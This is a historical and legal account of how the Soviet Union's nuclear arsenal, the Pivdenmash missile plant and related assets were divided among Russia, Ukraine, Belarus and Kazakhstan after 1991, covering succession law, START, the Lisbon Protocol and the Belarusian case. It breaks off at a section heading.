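# How the Soviet Union's Nuclear Weapons, Missile Factories and Launch Site Were Divided Among Its Successor States

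## The end of the Soviet Union and the rules for dividing its property

The Soviet Union, a federation of fifteen republics, broke up in the second half of 1991. Only the United States had a military and space complex of comparable size, and much of the Soviet complex was outside Russia. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had nuclear missiles. Ukraine also had a factory that built some of the heaviest of those missiles, and Kazakhstan had Baikonur, the launch site for Soviet crewed spaceflight. In the years that followed, Ukraine kept the factory and Kazakhstan kept the launch site, while the nuclear warheads went to Russia in exchange for compensation.

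In a state succession, such as the breakup of the Soviet Union, one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory, and the states involved must settle what happens to the old state's property, debts and treaties. A successor state takes over part of the old state's territory. A continuator state is a successor that other governments treat as the same legal person as the old state. Much of the argument in 1991 and 1992 was about whether to divide assets according to their location, Russia's claim to be the continuator, or a bargain among all the successor states.

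### How the union ended

Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow on 19–21 August 1991 to hold the union together, but its failure sped up the breakup. Estonia declared independence on 20 August, Latvia a day later and Ukraine on 24 August; Lithuania had done so in March 1990. Ukrainian voters backed independence in a referendum on 1 December. A week later Russia, Ukraine and Belarus founded the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a loose association, and on 21 December eight more republics joined them at a meeting in Almaty, Kazakhstan. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, resigned on 25 December.

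Russia and eleven of the other fourteen republics counted as successors to the Soviet Union. The remaining three, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, held that the Soviet Union had annexed them illegally in 1940 and that they were resuming their earlier statehood. They therefore claimed no Soviet property and stayed out of the talks on Soviet debt, according to a draft report by four international lawyers for the Council of Europe (1998).

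The military industry was spread over several of these republics because Soviet planners had treated the whole union as one territory and saw no need to keep a production chain within one republic. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a history of the Soviet nuclear inheritance, describes the long-range missile forces as a single system with communication cables running to Moscow. The design bureau and factory in Dnipro, Ukraine (Pivdenne and Pivdenmash, or Yuzhnoye and Yuzhmash in Russian) produced the SS-18 and SS-24 intercontinental missiles. Khartron, a firm in Kharkiv, designed guidance and targeting systems. The test range at Semipalatinsk was in Kazakhstan. Pivdenmash serviced missiles based in Russia, while the warheads in Ukraine needed Russian maintenance. However the new states divided the parts, none except perhaps Russia would get a complete working system,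 and even Russia would have gaps.

### Ukraine's laws of August and September 1991

Ukraine began claiming Soviet property on its territory before the union ended. On 24 August, its parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, declared independence and then voted to put all military units in the country under Ukrainian jurisdiction. On 10 September it passed a law on enterprises, institutions and organizations under union control. Budjeryn writes that with these acts the Rada asserted Ukraine's ownership of all Soviet assets left on its territory.

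About 750,000 Soviet troops were in Ukraine at the time. They included the 43rd Strategic Missile Army and the 46th Air Army, both of which had nuclear weapons, and it was unclear what the August vote meant for them. The September law was clearer, since it covered union enterprises such as the Pivdenmash plant. The vote and the law were both domestic acts, and Ukraine's parliament could not decide alone what the other republics were entitled to. But Ukraine had put its position on record more than three months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

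### Three answers to who inherits

The September law rested on the idea that an asset belongs to the state where it lies, which has a respectable legal history. International Crisis Group's *State Succession to the Immovable Assets of Former Yugoslavia* (1997), a legal memorandum on who owned former Yugoslav property in Bosnia, separates territorial assets from national ones. Under the traditional practice it describes, a successor gets the territorial assets on its soil, both movable and immovable, whether or not the old state survives and whether or not the successors have reached an agreement. National assets, which include gold reserves, currency accounts and embassies abroad, do have to be divided. I would guess that the territorial rule appeals to any new government mostly for practical reasons, because the government already controls the ground and needs nobody's agreement. The drawback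 is that successors gain or lose according to where the old state chose to invest. A republic that happened to host a missile plant keeps all of it, even though the whole union paid for it.

Russia claimed to continue the Soviet Union's legal identity, and on 13 January 1992 its foreign ministry sent governments a note asking them to treat Russia as the party to all Soviet treaties in force. Britain, France, Norway, Switzerland, Belgium and Finland accepted the claim, and Belgium concluded that it did not need to recognize Russia as a new state. Sweden recognized Russia as an independent state but also wrote that Russia was taking the Soviet Union's place. Edwin Williamson, then the US State Department's legal adviser, explained the American reasons in a speech that April. *Treaty Succession and Related Issues in the Wake of the Breakup* (Williamson, 1992) gives three: Russia was dominant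 in land, population, resources and military strength; India had kept its UN seat when Pakistan split off in 1947; and eleven republics had said at Almaty that they wanted Russia to take the Soviet seat on the Security Council.

As the continuator of the Soviet Union, Russia would keep any Soviet property it had not lost, and the other republics would have to show that a given item had passed to them. Russian officials pressed this argument hardest over nuclear weapons, denying that any other republic had a legitimate claim to them. But the Almaty decision concerned membership in international organizations, so a republic could support Russia's seat at the United Nations without conceding any missiles to it. Ukraine took roughly this position, and in a note of May 1992 it denied that Russia had any special status in the Soviet succession.

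The remaining answer was for all the successor states to inherit the property jointly and agree on shares. Vyacheslav Chornovil, a leader of the Ukrainian national-democratic party Rukh, argued for this in September 1991, after the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, suggested moving all Soviet nuclear weapons to Russia. He called Ukraine, like Russia, Kazakhstan and the other republics, "the rightful heir to all material and technical resources, including weapons", and found it odd that one state should hand its weapons to another. But he wanted the arsenal gradually eliminated under treaties among nuclear states.

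Williamson reached a similar principle from the American side. He held that when a state divides completely, each part has a valid claim to some of the assets and owes some of the debts, and that location is only one factor in deciding what is fair. He admitted that this principle doesn't specify who gets what, so Washington urged the republics to settle matters among themselves. Western creditors liked joint inheritance because it could let them pursue any one republic for the whole Soviet debt, and in October 1991 they got the republics to accept this arrangement, known as joint and several liability.

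### The 1983 Vienna Convention

The closest thing to a written code on these questions is the *1983 Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (Centre for International Law, 1983), a treaty that a UN conference adopted in April 1983. Article 8 defines state property as whatever the old state owned under its own internal law on the date of succession. For the Soviet Union, that included factories as well as army equipment. Property passes on that date (Article 10) and without compensation (Article 11), unless the states concerned agree or an international body decides otherwise.

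Two articles matter most here. Article 18 is for a state that dissolves and ceases to exist. Unless the successors agree on something else:

- immovable property goes to the successor on whose territory it lies;
- immovable property abroad goes to the successors in equitable proportions;
- movable property connected with the old state's activity in respect of a successor's territory goes to that successor;
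- all other movable property goes to the successors in equitable proportions.

Article 17 applies when a state loses part of its territory but survives. Its rules for movable property and for immovable property on the departing territory are the same as in the other article, and the departing state gets an equitable share of the remaining movable property. Article 17 does not mention immovable property abroad, so that presumably stays with the surviving state. Both articles leave room for claims to equitable compensation.

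Under Articles 40 and 41, debts similarly pass to the successors in equitable proportions, taking into account the property each receives. Under Article 31, each successor gets the archival documents it needs for normal administration and those that relate directly to its territory, and the successors divide the rest equitably.

None of this bound the Soviet republics in 1991. The Convention needs fifteen ratifications or accessions to enter into force, and it still has not done so. In *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property*, the former British diplomat and lawyer Anthony Aust counted seven parties in August 2009: Croatia, Estonia, Georgia, Liberia, Macedonia, Slovenia and Ukraine. Of the four republics with strategic nuclear weapons, only Ukraine is on his list. Even if the Convention entered into force, Article 4 would limit it to later successions unless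 the states involved exchanged declarations applying it to their own case, which Ukraine cannot do alone.

### Whether the rules are custom

A rule can bind states without a treaty if they generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. International Crisis Group described the Convention as broadly accepted evidence of traditional practice. UN lawyers went further, writing that its provisions represented the general legal opinion of the international community. But they had a stake in that conclusion because they were trying to get Germany to pay East Germany's outstanding UN contribution for 1990. Their dispute was also about debts after a merger of states, which is a different question from how to divide missiles after a breakup.

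Aust thought much less of the text, which the conference had adopted by 54 votes to 11 with 11 abstentions. In his judgment, it neither fully reflected customary law nor created law that states would generally accept. Its main fault was its reliance on equity, which gives negotiators no clear guidance on how to divide anything. The Yugoslav republics mostly used "old-fashioned horse-trading" to settle their succession in 2001. The Council of Europe study of practice in sixteen European states found few clear-cut rules on property and debts, beyond a preference for negotiated settlements.

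These assessments are compatible if we consider each rule separately. The rule that immovable property goes to the successor state where it is located is well established. Both the Convention and older practice support it, and the Czechs and Slovaks followed it when they divided Czechoslovakia. The arbitration commission for Yugoslavia held that such property passes exclusively to that state, regardless of who first financed it, which answers the objection that the whole union had paid for Ukraine's factories.

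Support for the movable-property rule is thinner, and the sources describe different rules. International Crisis Group reports a traditional practice in which movable assets on a successor's territory belong to that successor. Under the Convention, the property must be connected with the old state's activity in respect of that territory, so location alone is not enough. The difference hardly matters for office furniture, but it may decide which state owns a missile.

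### A factory, a missile and an embassy

The land and buildings of Pivdenmash go to Ukraine under both Article 17 and Article 18, so Russia has no claim to them even if it is legally the same state as the Soviet Union. The machine tools are movable, but decades of production in Dnipro tie them very closely to activity there. If the missile drawings count as state archives, Ukraine has a clear right only to those that relate directly to its territory or that it needs for normal administration, and a missile design seems to meet neither condition. No article preserves the Soviet orders that kept the plant busy.

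Now take an intercontinental missile in a silo at Pervomaisk, in southern Ukraine. The silo is immovable and becomes Ukrainian. The missile and its warhead are movable, and three readings are open:

- On the traditional practice, they belong to Ukraine because they are in Ukraine.
- On the Convention's test, Ukraine could argue that Soviet forces there were defending Ukrainian territory along with the rest.
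- Russia could reply that the missile served the whole union under Moscow's command and had no special connection with the ground around it.

The Russian reply looks stronger on the wording of the Convention, but it does not give Russia sole right to the missile. The successor states share movable property equitably when it has no tie to a particular territory, so Ukraine would be entitled to a share even if Russia is the continuator. States cannot usefully divide a warhead, but a state can accept money or goods for its share.

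Ownership of a Soviet embassy abroad depended almost entirely on Russia's legal status. If the union had dissolved, the building belonged to the successors in equitable proportions, but if the union survived as Russia, Article 17 gave the others no share. Swiss foreign ministry lawyers noticed the same difference in 1992 when they studied Yugoslav property abroad. American policy did not fully follow either view. Williamson treated Russia as the continuing state for UN membership but the union as completely broken up for treaties. He thought that, without an agreement, immovable property should pass equitably to all the republics, either directly or through compensation arrangements with Russia. Russia meanwhile seized the diplomatic property, and most of the republics later gave up their shares under the zero option, in which Russia took on the Soviet debt in return for the assets.

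### The NPT and START

Nuclear weapons also raised a problem under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which has two classes of member. The nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. All other members undertake not to acquire such weapons and accept international inspections of their nuclear material. The treaty has no provision for a nuclear-weapon state that breaks into several. Other governments let Russia take the Soviet place without dispute, which Williamson compared to its taking the Soviet seat on the Security Council. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could then join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, a status that was hard to reconcile with inheriting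 warheads.

A state is not bound by the NPT until it joins, so the United States and the European Community used diplomatic recognition to press the republics to join. On 12 December 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, said that republics seeking complete independence should join as non-nuclear states. The European Community made a similar demand. Baker allowed that the republics might decide collectively on the use of Soviet weapons, provided a single authority controlled the weapons, and the CIS agreements later that month kept one command for the time being. The US government was more anxious because NPT members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty indefinitely.

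The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991 after nine years of negotiation, but neither had ratified it when the union collapsed. It required each side to reduce its arsenal to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads within seven years. The treaty counted warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile or bomber, because inspectors could check missiles and bombers more easily than warheads. After the collapse, the inspectors needed access to bases in four countries. In October 1990, US defense lawyers had already named verification as a principal concern if the Soviet Union broke up.

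The United States at first wanted only Russia to ratify START, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine making separate arrangements with Moscow. All three objected. Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, replied that a non-nuclear Ukraine could hardly be party to a treaty about a nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn points out that this was not strictly true, because START limited missiles, bombers and launchers. But those systems all carried nuclear weapons, so admitting the three states as Soviet successors risked making their claim to the warheads look legitimate. If they were left out, however, they could turn inspectors away or obstruct the removal of the missiles. In May 1992 the United States and Russia accepted them as parties through the Lisbon Protocol, which also committed them to joining the NPT as non-nuclear states.

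## Nuclear weapons outside Russia: numbers, launch control and the first agreements

When the Soviet Union dissolved, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all had strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range weapons carried by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Ukraine and Belarus still had tactical weapons too, such as artillery shells, bombs and warheads for short-range missiles. The silos, bunkers and airfields were on the new states' land, but the launch codes for the strategic missiles came from Moscow. The agreements of December 1991 and May 1992 had to account for both facts.

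### The inventory

Most of the arsenal was in Russia. Norris, in *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago*, estimated that in January 1992 Russia had 77 percent of some 27,000 operational weapons, and it had all the missile submarines. The table gives Budjeryn's count for the other three states, with Norris's estimates in the last two rows, and uses NATO names for the missiles.

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
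|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 130 SS-19, 46 SS-24 | 104 SS-18 | 81 SS-25 |
| Warheads on ICBMs | 1,240 | 1,040 | 81 |
| Heavy bombers | 44 | 40 | none |
| Nuclear cruise missiles for the bombers | about 600 | 370 | none |
| All strategic warheads | about 1,840 | 1,410 | 81 |
| Tactical weapons | about 2,600 | no figure | more than 100 |
| Strategic warheads (Norris) | 1,750 | 1,400 | 100 |
| Tactical weapons (Norris) | 2,275 | none left | 725 |

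On these figures, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world and Kazakhstan the fourth. Each had more warheads on its territory than Britain, France and China combined (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995, *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*).

Sources agree closely on the ICBMs in Ukraine and Kazakhstan because each type carried a standard number of warheads (ten on an SS-18 or SS-24, six on an SS-19) and the Soviet Union had given the United States data on their locations for START. Bomber weapons are harder to count. One version of the Bear-H carried six cruise missiles and another sixteen, while a Blackjack carried twelve. De Andreis and Calogero list 40 such aircraft in Ukraine in late 1994 with 494 weapons, the most those aircraft could carry at once. But the cruise missiles were in storage, and there may well have been more of them than that. Budjeryn found accounts of their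 number ranging from 588 to more than 1,000.

START gave another set of totals because its rules counted fewer weapons on bombers than they carried. Under these rules, the Soviet declaration of September 1990 listed 1,360 warheads in Kazakhstan, 50 fewer than in the table. The bombers account for the whole difference.

Counts also vary by date. The same declaration listed 54 SS-25s in Belarus, Norris wrote of 72, and the number reached 81 because the Soviet military kept sending them. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, said in February 1992 that deployments in Russia and Belarus had continued as late as December 1991, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky, 1995).

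The figures for tactical weapons are the least reliable. Moscow kept them secret, and the army was already moving the weapons while outside analysts tried to count them. Estimates for Ukraine range from about 2,000 to 4,200. Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* gives 2,500, which is close to the middle of the more careful counts.

### How a launch order travelled

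The Soviet system for a quick response to a surprise attack had the name Kazbek and entered service in the early 1980s. Three people had a portable terminal, like the "football" that accompanies an American president: the Soviet president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. De Andreis and Calogero, who rely largely on the American command specialist Bruce Blair, describe how an order would have reached a missile:

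1. The president and the defense minister each sent half of a code over a dedicated channel.
2. An electronic device checked the two halves and combined them. Another device added the input of the chief of the General Staff, which completed the permission code.
3. The permission code went to the commander-in-chief of the force that was to fire, such as the Strategic Rocket Forces.
4. That commander and the General Staff issued a direct command to the launch crews.
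5. The crews, at least three people in each ICBM control center, received a preliminary command and then the codes that unblocked their missiles.
6. The crew entered the codes and carried out the launch. The warhead armed itself only after a sensor had registered the acceleration of lift-off.

The permission code authorized a launch, but the crew also needed unblocking codes to make the missile work. The blocking device was an electronic lock, which Americans call a permissive action link. By Blair's account, an ICBM needed a 12-digit key. The device gave the crew three tries before locking them out, and the missile blocked itself again after a set time. An unauthorized attempt automatically alerted the central command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles remotely. The leadership could also bypass the crews and fire land-based missiles itself.

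Further safeguards protected the weapons from anyone who got hold of one. Some had sensors that prevented an explosion until the weapon had gone through the conditions of its intended flight, such as the free fall of a bomb. Many long-range missiles checked their course against three stars and blew themselves up if they had strayed too far. Warheads in storage were in the custody of a separate branch of the defense ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, so that the troops who would fire a weapon did not hold it in peacetime. (Most ICBMs were an exception, since they stood ready with their warheads on.)

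### Launching and preventing a launch

Operational control, meaning the technical and legal power to order and carry out a launch, therefore stayed in Moscow when the borders changed. Ukraine would not have had the launch codes even if it had surrounded a missile base or won over its officers.

Even with the locks broken, Ukraine lacked the precise satellite measurements of the earth needed to aim a missile at a new target. The SS-24 could not strike anything closer than about 2,000 kilometers, which made it a poor weapon against European Russia. The SS-19 could fly shorter distances, but it ran on a toxic and volatile liquid fuel, and Ukraine could not maintain the missile properly. The bombers' cruise missiles had simpler locks and reportedly needed no launch codes from the national leadership, but the military had long since removed their target and guidance information, and Ukraine could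 not replace it.

Stopping a launch is much easier. The host states could do it by parking a truck on the roof of a silo, as De Andreis and Calogero note. This would work only if the host knew that a launch was coming, and it would not stop the road-mobile SS-25s in Belarus. The leaders of all three states asked for something more dependable, a key without which Moscow could not fire the weapons on their territory, but they did not get one. In April 1992 Yakov Aizenberg, the director of the guidance firm Khartron, confirmed to Ukrainian officials that engineers could not build a "blocking button" into the command system unless Russia agreed.

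That month Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, ordered his defense ministry to take administrative control of the strategic forces in the country. Administrative control is authority over a nuclear unit's troops, bases and upkeep, without the power to launch. It added little to Ukraine's military strength, but it meant Ukraine could delay the removal of weapons stored at the bases. This ability to delay, which required no launch codes, was the most useful power the host states gained from having the weapons on their territory.

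### Why Washington wanted one nuclear successor

US officials at first disagreed about whether all the weapons should go to Russia. Budjeryn reports that Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, initially welcomed their dispersal. They thought it would break up the old Soviet strategic complex and help the new states stay independent of Moscow. Baker worried about a "Yugoslavia with nukes", but the State Department's own intelligence bureau considered a war between Russia and Ukraine highly unlikely, even if Ukraine gained independent control of its weapons.

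The argument that prevailed in Washington was that the NPT's limit on the number of nuclear-weapon states would mean little if the collapse of one could produce four. No senior official there seriously expected the three states to attack the United States. On 3 December 1991, two days after Ukraine's independence referendum, NATO told Ukraine that it expected the country to adopt a non-nuclear policy and join the NPT. Between 15 and 20 December, Baker visited all four republics that had strategic weapons.

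The Soviet leadership had already taken a similar position on 5 September, when the Congress of People's Deputies, the highest Soviet legislature, resolved that command of the arsenal would remain central and that any republic seeking independence must join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Yeltsin wanted to move the weapons to Russia, but Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defense minister, would have left them where they were as long as Moscow controlled them, because he hoped to keep a single military space across the former union.

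The United States also offered money. In November 1991 a Harvard University study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, warned that the Soviet control system had not faced revolution or the secession of republics before, and that its designers had probably not prepared for them. The study helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, to sponsor a bill that would help pay for transporting, securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The Senate approved $500 million by 88 votes to 8 on 25 November, and the House of Representatives cut the sum to $400 million the next day. President George H. W. Bush signed the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act on 12 December. The act provided no new money, as Skootsky notes, so the Pentagon had to take the $400 million from its existing budget. The act began the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which later paid for much of the dismantling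 in all four states.

### The agreements of 21 and 30 December 1991

The founding agreement of the CIS promised joint control of nuclear weapons but left the procedure for later. The four nuclear republics supplied part of it at Almaty on 21 December. Their agreement, which appears in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994), has four main provisions:

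- Until Belarus and Ukraine were free of nuclear weapons, the Russian president would decide on any use, with the consent of the other three heads of state.
- Belarus and Ukraine would join the NPT as non-nuclear states.
- By 1 July 1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would ensure the withdrawal of tactical weapons to central bases next to the manufacturing plants, for dismantling under joint control.
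- All four governments would submit START to their parliaments.

At the same meeting, the CIS leaders put Shaposhnikov in temporary command of the armed forces. He was pleased that the strategic forces would stay under united control. But Kazakhstan did not promise to join the NPT, and the provision on use did not mention eliminating weapons from its territory. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, told reporters that a separate agreement would settle the question of its strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Won't Launch 1st Strike, 4 States Pledge*. He soon called Kazakhstan a temporary nuclear state.

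The CIS leaders met again in Minsk on 30 December and created a joint command for the strategic forces. Under the new agreement, which Russia in Global Affairs quotes, the Russian president would decide on nuclear use "by agreement with" the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and after consulting the other CIS members. The weapons in Ukraine would remain under the joint command until they were destroyed, with a deadline of 1 July 1992 for the tactical weapons and the end of 1994 for the strategic ones.

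The 1994 date was optimistic. On 17 January 1992 Kravchuk said he hoped to be rid of most of the weapons by 2000, because the former Soviet Union had only one center for destroying nuclear missiles, in the Urals. In April Ukrainian nuclear experts advised him that nobody could safely dismantle the missile systems by the end of 1994.

The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* describes the host states' role under the Minsk agreement as a right of veto. The veto was political, and nothing in the launch sequence enforced it. A special communications network connected the presidential offices in Almaty, Kyiv and Minsk with Yeltsin's so that he could ask for their consent, but the codes worked even if he did not ask or they refused. De Andreis and Calogero thought consultation would probably follow NATO practice, taking place if time and circumstances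 permitted.

Joint command did not last long either. For a while the commander of the CIS forces and the commander of its strategic forces each had a launch terminal, and it was unclear whether these two Russian officers answered to Yeltsin or to the council of CIS heads of state. Russia's defense minister, Pavel Grachev, objected that the CIS was not a state and so had no right to control nuclear weapons. The joint military command ended on 15 June 1993. Russia went back to the Soviet arrangement, in which its own president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff held the three terminals.

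### The withdrawal of the tactical weapons

The withdrawal of tactical weapons began well before the CIS was formed. According to Viktor Esin, a former general in the Soviet missile forces whom Budjeryn interviewed, the military began secretly withdrawing them from Eastern Europe, the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus in the late 1980s. Some 3,000 warheads left Eastern Europe between 1989 and August 1991, the last of them from eastern Germany. The army had probably emptied its depots in Armenia and Azerbaijan before the coup of August 1991, because of the fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. It apparently cleared the Baltic states soon after the coup.

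In the autumn of 1991 Bush and Gorbachev gave the withdrawal of tactical weapons a public justification. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and would take tactical weapons off its ships. Gorbachev made matching promises on 5 October and added the warheads of anti-aircraft missiles. Republics that were breaking away found it harder to object to the removal of weapons from their territory because these were arms control measures between Washington and Moscow. By January 1992 only Russia, Ukraine and Belarus still had tactical weapons.

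On 6 February Kravchuk said that about half of the 2,200 warheads in Ukraine had gone to Russia. He stopped the transfers later that month, and on 12 March he publicly explained that he had done so because Russia had given no guarantee that it was destroying the warheads. Belarus's acting defense minister complained on 14 March that he knew little about where or how Russia was destroying the weapons, but Belarus continued its shipments.

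Ukraine and Russia were quarreling at the time over the Black Sea Fleet and the rest of the Soviet forces in Ukraine. US officials judged that Kravchuk wanted political leverage and did not intend to keep the weapons, and Budjeryn thinks they were right. The Ukrainian parliament backed him on 9 April with a resolution that called for international oversight of the dismantling. The resolution also made security guarantees a condition of nuclear disarmament for the first time.

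On 10 April Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed on a procedure for verifying the destruction of the warheads, and on 16 April they signed a new transport agreement. De Andreis and Calogero give more weight to foreign pressure, especially from Baker. The procedure and the pressure probably both mattered, since the procedure gave Kravchuk a reason to do what the United States was demanding. The last shipment left on 5 May, almost two months before the deadline. By then the army had taken away bombs, anti-aircraft warheads, torpedoes and tactical cruise missiles. Belarus also gave up its tactical weapons that spring, without a special deal or anything in return.

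Some Ukrainians came to see this as the worst deal of the whole disarmament. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence in the 1990s, told RFE/RL that Russia had deliberately started with the weapons that were easiest to keep and use. He recalled Russian crews loading warheads around the clock, and Russians boasting afterward that they had taken the meat and left Ukraine the bones. He said Ukrainian observers saw a building that was supposedly the processing plant but were not let inside, so they never saw a warhead destroyed.

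Skipalskiy is right about the military value of these weapons, because a short-range weapon was far better suited to deterring a neighbor than an SS-24 was. Their locks were probably weaker as well. The Soviet army newspaper claimed in December 1991 that all tactical weapons had devices to prevent unauthorized use, but the Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev wrote that old ones had unreliable mechanical locks or none.

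His account of the halt fits the record less well. He remembers a two-week pause after his own service had argued against the transfer, but the documents indicate a pause of about six weeks and a public dispute over verification. It is also not quite true that Ukraine got nothing, because Russia reportedly agreed later to write off part of Ukraine's energy debt as compensation for the tactical warheads. But the weapons had already left by then, so Ukraine could no longer withhold them to get more. The complaint about the observers is the most serious, because Kravchuk had stopped the transfers to get verification.

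### The Lisbon Protocol

Dealing with the strategic weapons took longer, and the host states had a stronger position because START could not work unless they let inspectors in. American inspectors were due to visit bases and continuously monitor a site at Pavlohrad in Ukraine. In April 1992 the State Department drafted a protocol to add the three host states to the treaty. The foreign ministers of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, a senior Kazakh official and Baker signed it in Lisbon on 23 May 1992.

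Under Article I of the protocol to START, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine became parties to the treaty and jointly took on the Soviet Union's obligations. According to the official American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, the treaty's limits applied to the four states' combined forces, with no national quotas, and their territories counted as one. The United States could carry out ten inspections of missile warheads a year, all of them in Ukraine if it wished. Article II left the four states to divide the costs and reductions among themselves.

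Article V obliged Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". The deadline was vague because Ukraine's negotiators said they could not guarantee when an independent parliament would vote. Each of the three heads of state also sent Bush a letter promising to eliminate all nuclear weapons on his country's territory within seven years of START's entry into force. Without these letters, a state might have argued that it only had to reduce its arsenal in line with START. The three made the promise in letters because they would not sign a protocol that openly required them to disarm while Russia kept its weapons.

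The letters required the three states to eliminate the weapons from their territory. According to the American commentary, Washington expected that "as a practical matter" the warheads would go to Russia. The weapons were returned to Russia, but the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* goes further than the documents when it describes this as a commitment by the three states. START required the destruction of silos but generally not of the missiles inside them.

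The protocol also left open who owned the weapons in the meantime. Article I calls the four states successors only "in connection with the Treaty". According to the commentary, the negotiators chose this wording to avoid prejudging the republics' talks on dividing Soviet property. Yet the commentary also asserts that the three states neither owned nor independently controlled the weapons, and it bases this on the preamble's reference to a single unified authority. The inference is sound for control. In the American view, even the host states' right to be asked before a launch did not amount to control under the NPT, so they could have that right and still join as non-nuclear states. But the reference to a unified authority does not settle who owned the warheads, because a state can own something that another state operates.

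The signatories interpreted the protocol in incompatible ways. Kozyrev attached a statement that Russia considered the other three successor states non-nuclear from the moment of signing. Ukraine held that it had inherited a right to possess the weapons and was giving it up voluntarily, and it soon claimed to own them. Petr Kravchanka, the foreign minister of Belarus, later wrote that the protocol had made his country legally a nuclear state until it joined the NPT, although Belarus had no wish to be one.

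Ratification gave the host states another way to delay. START could enter into force only when all five parties had ratified it, and in November 1992 the Russian parliament added the condition that Russia would not complete the process until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the NPT. Russia intended the condition to hold the three states to their promises, but it also allowed any one of their parliaments to delay the largest arms reduction treaty of its time. Ukraine's parliament did so until the end of 1994.

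## Belarus and Kazakhstan: how each gave up its missiles

Like Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, but they gave up their missiles with far less argument. Belarus voted to join the NPT in February 1993 and asked for nothing in return. Kazakhstan claimed to be a nuclear state in the spring of 1992, then dropped the claim when its president visited Washington in May. The last strategic weapons left Kazakhstan in April 1995 and Belarus in November 1996. Belarus has since agreed to host Russian nuclear weapons again.

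### Belarus after Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 was in Ukraine, about ten kilometers from the Belarusian border, and the wind carried most of the fallout northwest. The cloud passed over about 70 percent of Belarus and contaminated about 20 percent of it. Budjeryn judges that no country suffered more for its size. The authorities handled the disaster badly, and many of the opposition members who entered parliament in March 1990 had campaigned for its victims. Stanislau Shushkevich, a nuclear physicist who later became the parliament's speaker, had also entered politics by campaigning for them.

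In July 1990, when Belarus was still a Soviet republic and more than a year before it had nuclear weapons of its own, its parliament declared the aim of making the country neutral and its territory a nuclear-free zone. Belarus had held its own UN seat since 1945, and that summer it and Ukraine tried to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. Moscow refused on the grounds that the two republics would have had to accept international inspections. In October the Belarusian foreign minister, Kravchanka, proposed a nuclear-free belt across central Europe at the UN General Assembly.

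Some in the government wanted to bargain. Pavel Kazlousky, the defense minister, called in April 1992 for a "sensible, civilized, political deal" with the West, and thought Belarus should wait before sending the missiles to Russia. He wanted to keep a common military space with Russia, which included the missiles, and had no interest in a Belarusian deterrent.

### Three missile divisions and a vote

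The 81 SS-25s in Belarus belonged to three divisions, at Lida, Mozyr and Postavy. Belarus had been one of the most militarized Soviet republics, and the bases were expensive for a small country. When the joint CIS arrangements began to fail, its government turned to Russia for help. On 20 July 1992 the two countries signed about twenty agreements, which put the three divisions and all their infrastructure under Russian jurisdiction and set a two-year schedule for removing the missiles. In Ukraine, by contrast, Kravchuk had claimed administrative control of the strategic forces that spring.

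The agreements met little resistance in Belarus. Communists had an overwhelming majority in parliament, and many of them drew little distinction between Belarus and Russia. The Belarusian Popular Front, whose members saw Russia as a historical oppressor, had won only about a tenth of the seats.

The Belarusian parliament debated START and the NPT on 4 February 1993. Kravchanka told the deputies that they did not need to demand security guarantees, because a non-nuclear Belarus would be in the care of the international community, and that Belarus could not be a nuclear state in theory or in practice. Shushkevich said more bluntly, "we have nothing to do with these weapons." A few members of the old guard objected that Russian missiles preserved something of the Soviet Union and gave Belarus a great power's protection. The nationalists mostly attacked the military agreements with Russia, which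 the parliament was considering at the same time, because they thought the agreements were incompatible with neutrality. The parliament approved both the treaties and the agreements, and Belarus became the first of the three host states to vote to join the NPT.

In July 1993 Shushkevich took the accession documents to Washington, where the United States committed an initial $59 million in Cooperative Threat Reduction aid. Belarus had not made the vote conditional on the aid. James Goodby, who negotiated the American aid agreements, told Budjeryn that getting Belarus to disarm had been like "kicking open an open door."

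### Lukashenka stops the withdrawal

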